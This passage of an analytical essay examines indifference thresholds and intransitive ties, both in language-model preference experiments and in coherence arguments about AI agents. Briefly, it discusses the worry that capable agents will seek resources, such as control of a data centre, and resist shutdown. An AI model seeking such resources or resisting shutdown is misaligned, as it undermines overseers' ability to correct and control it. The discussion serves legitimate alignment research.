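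The main difficulty is that detecting the difference between 50 and 55 per cent takes about 400 choices from the same pair. Tversky used 20, and Dohmen and Gerasimou used five. Over 400 repetitions, people would get bored, remember their answers or change their tastes. An experimenter could pool the answers of many people, but if their thresholds differed, the average would climb gradually even if each person's choices jumped sharply. A single person whose threshold varied from day to day would show the same gradual climb.

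Asking people directly would avoid some of this. An experimenter could show them a list of sure sums, from low to high, and ask at which sums they are certain they prefer a lottery, at which they are certain they prefer the money, and at which they are unsure. *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, the April 2025 version of Dohmen and Gerasimou's study, lists such imprecise preferences among possible explanations for changing choices, citing 2015 work by Robin Cubitt and colleagues. But a range of unsure answers could come from a threshold or from conflicting standards, so the experimenter would still need the small-improvement test. Unsure answers also don't affect what people are paid unless the experiment ties a payment to them.

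Gerasimou's payment rule would do this for pairs, since a person who chooses both options agrees to receive one of them at random. With lotteries instead of gift cards, an experimenter could vary the gap between the options in small steps and see where people stop accepting the random draw. Someone with a strict preference too slight to bother about might still accept the draw, though, and their answers would look the same as those of someone who could not see the difference.

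## Experiments with language models: preferences, ties and fitted utilities

Language models are convenient subjects for experiments on indifference. A researcher can ask a model the same question in 400 separate conversations and nothing carries over from one to the next, whereas a person would get bored and remember earlier answers. But most researchers still force a choice between two options, so an indifferent model has to pick one.

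### Fitting utilities to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted utility functions to the choices of 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. The most capable, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out in 2024. The researchers wrote 500 outcomes as short sentences, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. In each prompt, they labelled two outcomes A and B, asked the model which it would prefer, and told it to reply with one letter. In most experiments they repeated each prompt ten times. They also swapped the order of the outcomes and pooled the answers to get, for each pair, a single probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other.

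There are 124,750 pairs of 500 outcomes, too many to ask about them all. A program therefore picked the pairs, favouring those whose estimated utilities were close and those whose outcomes had been in few comparisons so far. The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

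where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the chance is 84 per cent.

The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting for 28 combinations of model and subject, and every fit predicted more than 85 per cent of held-out choices.

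A threshold agent could also pass that 85 per cent mark. The earlier agent with a threshold of 1 and utilities spread evenly between 0 and 10 is indifferent in 19 per cent of pairs. If it tosses a coin in each of these, its true utility function predicts all the other choices and half of the coin tosses, for an accuracy of about 90 per cent. High accuracy shows that one ranking explains most choices, but the agent may still have no strict preference in many pairs.

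### What the coherence measures miss

Mazeika and colleagues define completeness in the usual way, which allows indifference, but they measure it by how confidently a model chooses. This measure actually reflects how often a model is indifferent or noisy. Larger models were more confident. Smaller thresholds in larger models would produce this trend, but so would less noise. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) instead uses "completeness" to mean the probability that the model's answer is one of the options on the menu.

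Mazeika and colleagues measured transitivity by sampling sets of three outcomes and computing the probability of a cycle. This probability was below 1 per cent for the largest models. The implications for indifference depend on how one counts cycles. Intransitive indifference contains no strict cycle, so a count based on the majority answer for each pair cannot detect it.

If one instead draws a single answer for each pair, a threshold agent that tosses a coin to settle ties has a one-in-four chance of forming a cycle on any three outcomes with at least two tied pairs. For an agent with a threshold of 1 and utilities spread evenly from 0 to 12, just under 4 per cent of randomly sampled sets of three have that many ties, so fewer than 1 per cent produce a cycle, even though the agent is indifferent in 16 per cent of pairs. A researcher looking for intransitive indifference would do better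 to sample sets of outcomes that are close in value.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests transitivity at two levels of certainty. The weaker test requires a single ranking that the model follows in at least 50 per cent of its choices on every pair, and the stricter test requires at least 90 per cent. A threshold agent that tosses a coin when indifferent passes the weaker test, but fails the stricter one if it is indifferent between any two options. A noisy agent without a threshold can produce the same results, so they do not show whether the model has a threshold.

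### The expected-utility test

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utility a model gives a lottery equals the lottery's expected utility. They fitted utilities to lotteries, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, in the same way as to the other outcomes. The average difference between a lottery's fitted utility and its expected utility was smaller in models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

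The trend was similar when the models had to infer the probabilities, for example when they compared a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election with particular candidates winning it. The correlation between a model's MMLU score and its error was about −0.68.

This test is more demanding than it may look, because the gaps between fitted utilities come from how often a model chooses one outcome over another and need not match the gaps implied by its attitude to risk. A small error is evidence that the two scales agree.

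However, a threshold agent can pass this test too, because its underlying utility is linear in probabilities. It violates independence only when mixing two lotteries with a third turns a strict preference into indifference. To detect this, an experimenter has to present the pair to the model before and after mixing, and allow a tie as an answer. Averaging the errors in fitted utilities over many lotteries would not reveal it.

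Finally, Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. An agent with an indifference threshold k would also often miss the top option when others were within k of it. Reporting how far the chosen options were below the top one would be more informative.

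### Always picking "A"

When a model has to choose between two outcomes labelled "A" and "B", it sometimes gives the same letter even after the outcomes are swapped. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" in both orders. It consistently chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They interpret the repeated "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference when forced to choose. In other close comparisons, GPT-4o also tended to favour "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B".

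When a model answers "A" whichever option is listed first, pooling the two orders counts its answers as a 50–50 split between the options. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities fitted to the pooled data predicted held-out choices much better, and they take this as strong evidence that the repeated letter expresses indifference. But pooling would also improve the predictions if the repeated letter were only a bias.

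Suppose a model assigns three outcomes values of 1.2, 0.6 and 0, adds 1 to whichever outcome is labelled "A", and picks the higher total. When two outcomes differ by 0.6, it picks "A" in both label orders. When they differ by 1.2, it picks the better outcome in both orders. Pooled over the two orders, its choices show indifference between neighbouring outcomes but a strict preference for the best over the worst, as they would for an agent with a threshold of 1. A constant bias towards one label therefore produces a semiorder, even if the model could rank all three outcomes perfectly without labels.

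A tie option can help separate these explanations. An indifferent model should use it, whereas a model merely biased towards "A" should keep choosing "A".

The car example could also be extended into a small-improvement test. GPT-4o presumably prefers $3,100 to $3,000, and $3,200 to $3,100. If it still answered "A" in both orders when choosing between the car and each of these sums, a constant threshold could not explain the ties, because two noticeable improvements would have failed to break them. Mazeika and colleagues report results only for the three widely spaced sums, and those results fit a threshold, conflicting standards and a label bias equally well.

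### Offering a tie

Few studies let a model answer that it has no preference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) did in *Randomness, Not Representation*, responding to one of the most widely noticed results in *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues had inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two people from different countries it would rather save, covering every pair of 11 countries in both orders. They used two rating scales, one with "No preference" in the middle and one without.

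GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair of countries when offered that middle option, but its ratings formed a hierarchy when it was forced to choose.

The experiment does not settle how GPT-4o values lives. Khan and colleagues always compared one life with one life and averaged the ratings, while Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives and fitted a curve. Mazeika and colleagues also anticipated that a model might deny favouring any country if asked outright, so they could regard "No preference" as such a denial.

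A useful follow-up would ask the model to choose between saving two American lives and saving one Japanese life, with the tie option still available. A model that values lives equally should save the two Americans, while the fitted exchange rate implies that it should save the one Japanese person. If the model again answered "No preference", it would probably be declining to rank lives at all, and neither equal values nor the fitted utilities would describe it well.

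In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, both in the abstract and in 3,000 dilemmas. The models could also choose one of two neutral answers, "Equal Preference" or "Depends". In the abstract comparisons, between 48.2 and 100 per cent of each model's answers were neutral. In the dilemmas, Llama models mostly still picked a side, some Mistral models gave neutral answers almost every time, and Gemma-3-4B answered "Equal Preference" about 70 per cent of the time.

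The tie option also changed how well a model's abstract rankings matched its choices in the dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when both formats forced a choice and about 0.7 when only the abstract comparisons allowed neutrality. Dropping pairs without a firm preference seems to have left a more reliable ranking. When both formats allowed neutrality, the correlation was near zero or negative for many models, because too few firm choices remained.

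"Equal Preference" suggests a small gap and "Depends" suggests conflicting standards, but a model's choice of words is weak evidence for either. Mahajan and colleagues excluded neutral answers from their rankings, so they did not test whether the ties were transitive. Their 16 values make only 120 pairs, so every set of three could be checked for two ties and a strict preference.

*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) uses a design that can test whether models use a tie option correctly. The prompt describes a user who is, for example, indifferent between vivid and muted finishes. The model then chooses on the user's behalf, with or without a tie option. Because the prompt specifies the user's preferences, researchers can count how often the model reports a tie when the user is indifferent.

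### One noisy ranking or several

Fitting a single utility function treats all inconsistency as noise around one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this assumption on seven open-weight models. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks, covering the populations of US cities, the half-lives of isotopes, the funniness of jokes, and whom a runaway car should sacrifice. Each pair appeared in both orders and in four wordings, and the models had to choose one item.

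Chawla and colleagues measured violations of strong stochastic transitivity, the condition that if x beats y and y beats z at least half the time, x must beat z at least as often as in either of those comparisons. In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were larger than sampling error around a single noisy ranking would produce. They persisted when the researchers analyzed each wording and order separately. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

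A constant threshold cannot explain these violations. Chawla and colleagues rank the items by how often they win and count a violation only when the highest of three items beats the lowest too rarely. An agent with a constant threshold never produces such a violation, because widening the gap between two options can only turn its random choices into reliable ones.

Their result is weaker evidence against the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. Random utility models are guaranteed to satisfy strong stochastic transitivity only if the noise is equally large for every option, although Chawla and colleagues claim that all such models satisfy it. The Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose x has an average utility of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, while y and z have averages of 0.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1. Then y beats z almost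 always, but x beats z only 63 per cent of the time. This resembles Fishburn's example of a gamble that is hard to compare with several sums of money.

Chawla and colleagues propose that intransitivity arises because a model switches between several transitive rankings. They fitted a mixture of rankings that also allowed for some random answers. In the runaway-car task, the effective number of rankings was 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, although Gemma's number was 3.1 for jokes. The mixture often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did. But in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture collapsed to one ranking, so switching cannot account for the intransitivity there.

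In this mixture, a random answer is equally likely for close and distant pairs. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar assumption, combining smooth noise with lapses that occur at a uniform rate. A threshold produces random answers only for close pairs. One could add a threshold to either model and see whether its predictions improve.

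Other work following *Utility Engineering* casts doubt on whether a model has a single utility function. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a described person would pay for various items. If the person would pay £20 for one item and £15 for another, they should pay £5 to swap the £15 item for the £20 one. Ford and colleagues found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. A threshold could explain small discrepancies but not large ones. For example, if each of the three answers could be wrong by up to £1, the swap price could differ from £5 by at most £3.

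Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o's utilities changed little when they translated the prompts into six other languages, added typing errors, or put the question after a long software task. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) finds that a model's rankings of countries shift with the context in which it is deployed. A researcher who pools answers from several contexts could therefore mistake a change of ranking for indifference.

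### Seven-step ladders

Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, came closest to running a small-improvement test. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three worse and three better variations of each, which together with the original made a ladder of seven steps. After checking the ladders with another language model, they kept 100. They then compared every step of each ladder with 30 fixed statements, ten times in each order.

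A model passes on a given ladder and statement if it never chooses a higher step less often than a lower one. GPT-5.4 passed in 41.3 per cent of cases without reasoning and 58.6 per cent when it could reason before answering. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed in 54.1 and 74.3 per cent, and Nano, the smallest version, in 25.3 and 58.2 per cent. Reasoning raised the pass rate of all three models, and Mini passed more often than the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without it.

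Ajavi and colleagues interpret a failure as intransitive preference, in which a model prefers X to Y and an improved X to X, but Y to the improved X. Some failures may only reflect indifference. If a model chooses at random whenever it compares a statement with either of two neighbouring steps, there is a 44 per cent chance that it will choose the higher step less often than the lower one in 20 trials of each. A model that expressed indifference by always choosing the option labelled "A" would choose each step exactly half the time and pass, so two equally indifferent models could get very different scores.

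The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero. This makes the model less likely to choose at random, but also means that running a prompt ten times provides little more information than running it once.

The same data could help to distinguish a threshold from conflicting standards. Researchers could count how many steps of a ladder a model chooses about half the time against the same statement, then check whether it distinguishes between those steps when it compares them directly. Without a tie option, though, the count would still depend on how the model chooses when indifferent.

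### A threshold for noisy judges

In 1967, the statisticians Rao and Kupper extended the logistic model of choice to allow ties. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) explains a tie in their model as a case where two objects are equally good or the judge's perception is not sharp enough to tell them apart. The chance that i beats j is

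P(i beats j) = exp(u_i) / (exp(u_i) + t·exp(u_j)), where t = exp(k).

The judge perceives the difference in utility plus some noise, and names a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds the threshold k. When k is zero, t is 1 and the formula becomes the ordinary logistic rule, or Bradley-Terry model.

With equal utilities and t = 3, each option wins a quarter of the time, and the judge declares a tie in the remaining half. More generally, ties make up (t − 1)/(t + 1) of the comparisons between equally good options, so a share of 20 per cent would mean t is 1.5.

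The next table uses t = 3, which makes k about 1.10. The fifth column assumes the judge has to choose and tosses a coin instead of declaring a tie. The last column uses the ordinary logistic rule, with no threshold and all utilities reduced by 18 per cent.

| Gap in utility | i wins | Tie | j wins | i chosen when forced | Logistic rule, no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
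| k | 50% | 40% | 10% | 70% | 71% |
| 2k | 75% | 21% | 4% | 86% | 86% |
| 3k | 90% | 9% | 1% | 94% | 94% |

The last two columns are almost identical, so a good fit to forced choices does not rule out a threshold. The fitted utilities shrink to account for the coin tosses. Distinguishing 70 per cent from 71 per cent would take about 7,000 answers on a single pair, but a few answers with a tie option would show that this judge often sees no difference.

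*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes the judge in this model as unable to distinguish competitors whose scores differ by less than the threshold. This is true only if the difference is the one the judge perceives, which can differ from the actual gap in scores. In the table, the judge names a winner half the time even when the options are equally good, and sometimes declares a tie at a gap of 3k. The model is therefore a noisy version of threshold expected utility, with no sharp line between indifference and strict preference.

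Another tie model, proposed by Davidson in 1970, keeps the odds of winning against losing equal to the ratio of the options' strengths, exp(u_i) to exp(u_j). In the Rao-Kupper model, the two can differ. At a gap of k in the table, the strengths are 3 to 1, but i wins five times as often as it loses. In both models, ties become rarer as the gap grows. If a language model's ties were equally common at every gap, neither tie model would fit, and refusal or conflicting standards would explain the ties better.

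### Ties in reward modelling

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to predict which of two responses people will prefer. The usual method applies the Bradley-Terry model to forced choices. If an annotator has no preference, the label is random, but the method still trains the reward model to score the chosen response higher. When each pair has only one label, there is no opposing label to offset this error.

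People declare ties when they can. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* notes that ties are frequent in comparisons of chatbots, and that earlier work counted each tie as half a win and half a loss. This is adequate for ranking chatbots, but it can distort the gaps between them. Suppose one chatbot wins 50 per cent of its comparisons with another, ties 40 per cent and loses 10 per cent. Splitting the ties gives it a score of 70 per cent, which corresponds to a gap of 0.85 in the Bradley-Terry model. For the same results, the Rao-Kupper model gives a gap and a threshold of 1.10 each.

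*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) applies the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models to direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Training on a tied pair moves the two rewards closer together, because a tie is most likely when they are equal. For a pair with a winner, the Rao-Kupper version needs the winner's reward lead to be larger by k to give the win the same probability as in the original method.

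*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports that modelling ties was beneficial in extensive experiments. However, it had no preference data with ties marked by human annotators, because such data is slow and expensive to collect. The experiments therefore support the statistical method but do not show how much it gains from real human indifference. For instance, if annotators marked ties to finish sooner, it would be a mistake to move the rewards of the tied responses closer together.

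### A test that would separate the explanations

Researchers have already used most of the parts of a better experiment, but in separate studies. A model might report a tie because it rounds the value of each option, because it has a threshold, or because its standards conflict. To tell these apart, an experimenter could:

1. Build a chain of outcomes that improves in small steps, and compare outcomes one step apart, two steps apart, and so on.
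2. Show every pair in both orders, and record the orders separately before pooling them.
3. Repeat each question many times, with a tie option and without one.
4. Find an outcome outside the chain that ties with a member of the chain, then improve that member, first slightly and then by steps that the model notices in direct comparisons.
5. Take pairs the model strictly ranks and pairs it leaves tied, and mix both options with the same third lottery.

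| Comparison | Rounding | Constant threshold | Conflicting standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in the chain | Tied, except at a boundary between rounded values | Tied if the steps are small enough | Strictly ranked, if each step improves one standard and harms none |
| Outcomes further apart | Ties form separate blocks | Ties overlap, and end at a fixed distance | Strictly ranked |
| Noticeable improvements needed to break a tie | One | One or two | Possibly many |
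| Mixing both options with a third | Can create or remove a strict preference | Can remove a strict preference but not create one | Changes nothing |

For example, suppose seven outcomes are worth 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 2 and 2.4. A model that rounds to the nearest whole number ties the first two, the next two and the last three, so it strictly ranks two of the six neighbouring pairs. A model with a threshold of 1 ties all six neighbouring pairs and outcomes two steps apart, but strictly ranks outcomes three or more steps apart.

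The options in the chain must be hard to compare. If they are sums of money, a model will detect a $1 difference from the digits, so the chain will not reveal a threshold that affects harder comparisons. Lotteries with several prizes would work better because comparing their expected values takes some arithmetic. The experimenter could also vary how long the model reasons before answering. More reasoning should shrink a threshold caused by limited computation, but it may not resolve a conflict between standards.

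Repetition is useful only if the answers can vary, so the temperature should be above zero. With some models, it is quicker to read the probability of each answer directly. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* does this and treats an equal split as indifference, provided the model has no bias towards the first option. A researcher could use this method to distinguish a flat band at 50 per cent from a gradual rise without collecting thousands of answers.

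The outcomes should also be mundane. A model may have learned in training to answer "No preference" whenever a question concerns nationality or human lives, and would then report a tie however large the difference was. Comparing one life with two, or a small flat with a much better one at the same rent, would show whether a model chooses the tie option regardless of the outcomes.

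## Arguments about AI agents: when a utility function is a sound model

Researchers who worry about advanced AI often model it as an expected-utility maximiser. Their main justification is the coherence argument, which has three steps:

1. Unless an agent behaves as an expected-utility maximiser, it is liable to follow dominated strategies, which leave it worse off by its own standards than another strategy it could have followed.
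2. Sufficiently capable AI agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Sufficiently capable AI agents will therefore behave as expected-utility maximisers.

People who make this argument often add that such agents will probably seek resources and resist being shut down. A threshold agent is a good test case because it violates transitivity and independence without being obviously foolish.

### From taxi rides to hospital budgets

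The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in 2007. He claimed to derive expected utility from an agent's need to avoid vulnerabilities, without assuming the axioms. In one of his examples, someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. Eliezer Yudkowsky repeats this example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

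Yudkowsky gives an example with no preference cycle and no exploiter. A hospital administrator has $100 million and wants to save as many lives as possible. If he pays $1 million for a transplant that saves one life but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could have saved more lives for less money. To avoid such mistakes, he must act as if he put a consistent price on a life, except when an option costs more than he has left.

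Now suppose the administrator has a threshold of one life. He chooses 100 times between two programmes with the same price, one of which saves 3.6 lives on average and the other 3. He never notices the difference, so he tosses a coin each time. He saves about 330 lives when he could have saved about 360, which he would strictly prefer. Step 1 therefore has some force against a threshold agent, even if nobody is trying to exploit it.

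The essay's treatment of weak preferences is less convincing. Yudkowsky describes someone with cyclic tastes in pizza who pays a penny to trade their way back to the pizza they started with. In a footnote, he concedes that a preference might be too weak to be worth a penny, and asks the reader to imagine a stronger one, such as not wanting one's house to burn down. This works for a cycle of strict preferences, but not when A ~ B, B ~ C and A ≻ C. Making the differences between A and B and between B and C large enough for the agent to notice turns its preferences into an ordinary ranking, which can't be exploited in this way.

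Yudkowsky's argument for independence uses a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning halved. Suppose someone with these preferences gets to play an option from the first pair only if a coin lands heads, and a switch determines which option they play. Before the toss, they would pay a penny to set the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands heads, they would pay another penny to set it back.

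A threshold agent would never strictly prefer to make both payments, because mixing cannot reverse its preferences. At worst, it is indifferent to the switch until after the toss. Making a plan beforehand and sticking to it, as defenders of Allais's pattern sometimes recommend, is a bad idea for a threshold agent in this situation, because it is less able to tell which option is better before the toss.

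### Are there any coherence theorems?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects step 1. In his 2023 post "There are no coherence theorems", he argues that no theorem shows that an agent must behave as an expected-utility maximiser to avoid dominated strategies.

Thornley reviews the theorems cited in support of expected utility. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and its relatives start from axioms about preference and do not concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that people whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they put no constraints on preferences. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky takes to be the real argument for expected utility, does concern dominated strategies. But it assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it does not apply to a threshold agent.

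Thornley also criticises Omohundro for treating the absence of cycles as if it implied transitivity. A threshold agent is a counterexample, because it has no strict cycles but its indifference is intransitive.

Critics replied that some coherence theorems are easy to prove. Suppose an agent puts a price on every switch from one state of the world to another, and no round trip ever costs it money overall. If it would pay to move from A to B and from B to C, then it must demand payment to move from C back to A.

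A threshold agent satisfies this theorem. If money is measured in units of utility, the agent strictly prefers to switch only when it pays less than the gain in utility minus k. If that limit is its price, the gains cancel over a round trip of three switches and the prices add up to −3k. Nobody can make money from an agent with these prices, yet its indifference is still intransitive, so the theorem rules out cycles but does not establish expected utility.

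A stronger reply is that an exploiter can use the agent's lack of preference between two goods, swapping them in whichever direction completes a money pump. But the agent is free to refuse such a swap. A threshold agent that refuses anything strictly worse than an option it has already turned down can lose at most k in ordinary trading (see the section on exploitation).

Critics also challenged Thornley to describe a capable, useful system with incomplete preferences. A program that ignores small differences to save computation is a plausible example, if one treats its ties as gaps in its preferences. Its owner might even be worse off replacing it with a program that ranks every option.

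Some of the disagreement is about the word "theorem". Yudkowsky's general claim, which is looser than the one Thornley attacks, is that avoiding a particular kind of self-defeating behaviour corresponds to having a particular kind of consistency. Theorems of that sort exist, but step 3 requires one that covers every departure from expected utility, and Thornley is right that the usual citations do not supply it.

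### A theorem without trades

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) uses no trades or exploiters. An agent moves from state to state, knows exactly where each action leads, and cares only about its final state. Suppose it can reach any state at each step but always stays where it is. Staying in X reveals that X is at least as good as Y, and staying in Y reveals the reverse, so X and Y must be equally good. This holds for every pair, so the behaviour is optimal only if all the final states have the same value.

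A threshold agent can behave this way when its states differ in value. Suppose eleven states in a row are worth 0, 0.9, 1.8 and so on up to 9. At each step the agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring state. With k = 1, it never notices the difference between neighbours. If it stays put whenever it is indifferent, its behaviour would be optimal only if all eleven states had the same value. But if it compared the two ends of the row directly, it would strictly prefer the better one.

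Wentworth and Lorell point out that their result extends to agents that are only approximately optimal. For these agents, inconsistent choices between two states show that the states' values differ by at most some margin. If the margin is 1, the values of neighbouring states can differ by up to 1, and those at the ends of the row by up to 10. This version fits the threshold agent, but its bound on the difference between the ends loosens as the row gets longer.

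### Whether capable agents will shed their thresholds

Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he suggests that people may be unable to see a powerful machine's remaining mistakes, in which case it might still make sense to model the machine as coherent. His suggestion is more plausible for single choices than for the combined results of many. An auditor who couldn't judge any one of the hospital administrator's decisions might still notice that a similar hospital had saved 30 more lives.

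Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that there is pressure toward coherence but no guarantee of it. An incoherent agent or its designers may reform its preferences, or more coherent agents may outcompete it. For example, if an agent is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls, she expects it to settle on a value of exactly twelve.

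If this agent has a constant threshold, a red ball is really worth 12.5 blue ones, the midpoint of the range. When every price in the range is equally likely, buying on a coin toss loses the agent an average of 0.625 blue balls per offer, while valuing the red ball at 12 loses it only 0.025. The agent therefore gains from settling on one price, even a slightly wrong one, which it can use for every later offer. An agent that keeps facing unfamiliar options has less incentive to do this, because it has to work out a new value each time.

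Grace does not claim to know how strong these pressures are, and notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. Training could act faster on AI systems. When developers use reinforcement learning to reward an agent for its results, a strategy that goes in circles scores badly. Training can also correct errors that the agent cannot detect. If an agent loses 0.6 on each of a hundred decisions, its total falls by 60, and developers can reward it for the total. This correction works only if the reward is accurate enough and the same kinds of decision recur.

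Success at a difficult task is some evidence of coherence. An agent that kept undoing its own work would be unlikely to complete a long series of steps that build on one another. But a threshold agent could complete them, as long as the important steps were worth more than k to it. Success is therefore evidence against cycles and very large thresholds, but not against small thresholds.

More computation should also reduce the threshold k. As k approaches zero, threshold expected utility approaches ordinary expected utility, because the agent strictly prefers the better of two lotteries once k is smaller than the difference in their expected utilities. At any positive k, though, some lotteries are still too close in expected utility for the agent to rank.

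How much k matters depends on the size of the gaps the agent encounters and the difficulty of its problems. In the earlier sampling example, taking 20,000 samples per option instead of 200 reduced the threshold from 2 to 0.2. But if the agent then faces problems whose outcomes are ten times as variable, the threshold is 2 again.

Some problems require much more computation. Simon's estimate of 10²⁴ variations for sixteen moves of chess implies about 32 possibilities per move. A program that examines every variation therefore needs about a thousand times as much computation to look two moves further ahead.

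Better calculation need not reduce incomparability. The agent described earlier, with two utility functions for money, could calculate both exactly and still have no preference between £60 and a coin toss for £100.

### How large the error gets

As explained earlier, a threshold agent's shortfall is at most k in a single choice. Over n separate choices, the total shortfall can reach nk.

The average loss is usually lower. Suppose k = 1 and the gap between the two options in each choice is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that tosses a coin loses 0.25 per choice on average, or 250 over 1,000 choices. An agent whose habit always leads it to the worse option, such as picking the quicker option when that one is always worse, loses an average of 500 over the same choices.

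A shortfall of 250 is small if the agent achieves 100,000 in total, but serious if it achieves 500. Even when the shortfall is small, the utility model may be useless for predicting which of two similar options the agent will pick, because that also depends on how the agent breaks ties.

The model can also be badly wrong about unlikely events. With k = 1, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 500 lowers expected utility by only 0.5, which is too little for the agent to notice. An exact maximiser would give up 0.4 to remove this risk, but the threshold agent is indifferent. If it runs the same risk 1,000 times, it has a 63 per cent chance of suffering the loss at least once. Anyone relying on the utility model would expect the agent to take small precautions that it may skip.

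However, whether a threshold agent ignores a small probability depends on the stake. At odds of 1 in 1,000, it notices any stake above 1,000, and at odds of one in a billion, any stake above a billion. If its utilities have no upper limit, it may pursue a tiny chance of an enormous gain. But if no two outcomes differ by more than 10,000 in utility, it never notices a change in probability of 1 in 10,000 or less.

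An agent with intransitive indifference can still be dangerous. If controlling a data centre would raise its expected utility by 50, an agent with an indifference threshold of 1 strictly prefers to control it, just as an exact maximiser would. The worry that AI systems will seek resources therefore depends on whether they have goals that large amounts of resources would serve, not on whether they satisfy the expected-utility axioms exactly.

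### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that being able to model an agent as an expected-utility maximiser reveals very little about it. For any agent, one can define a utility function over complete histories of the world, including the agent's own actions. After each history, the function gives 1 to the action the agent would in fact take and 0 to every other action. Any agent, even a robot that only twitches, perfectly maximises the function defined this way from its own behaviour.

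A twitching robot has no goals in the ordinary sense, so Shah concludes that coherence arguments alone do not show that AI will be goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this argument as technically sound but claims that Shah misses an important connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also concludes that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

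A threshold agent too maximises a function of Shah's kind, although it has no von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function over lotteries. No option appears in more than one comparison, so any behaviour passes the test, as in the earlier case where B counted as a different outcome whenever the alternative changed.

Wentworth and Lorell reply that a utility function has content when its inputs are specified. Their theorem excludes some behaviour because the agent cares only about the final state. If rewards could also be chosen for every earlier step, any behaviour would be optimal under some choice of rewards.

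| What the agent's utility depends on | Behaviour it rules out |
|---|---|
| The complete history, including the agent's actions | None |
| Rewards at each step, chosen afterwards to fit the behaviour | None |
| Only the final state | Inconsistent choices between final states that differ in value |
| A quantity named in advance, such as lives saved | Any choice that yields less of it than another available choice |

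Grace objects that a utility function may fit an agent's behaviour but not its motives. In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. An observer could suppose that the program wanted exactly this sequence, but if it wanted the user to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change.

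Shah replies to critics that he does expect people to build goal-directed AI. He thinks the reasons lie in what people want from AI and how they train it, and that one has to argue for them separately.

To get predictions from a utility model, one has to decide in advance which outcomes it covers and then test it on new choices. A function that assigns one number to each of 500 outcomes makes a prediction for all 124,750 pairs. Shah's function, by contrast, can be filled in only by someone who already knows what the agent would do. A threshold adds one number to the first model and is worth including if it improves predictions for close pairs. If the gaps in utility are all large, the ordinary utility function is probably enough.

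### Why accepting shutdown requires incomparability

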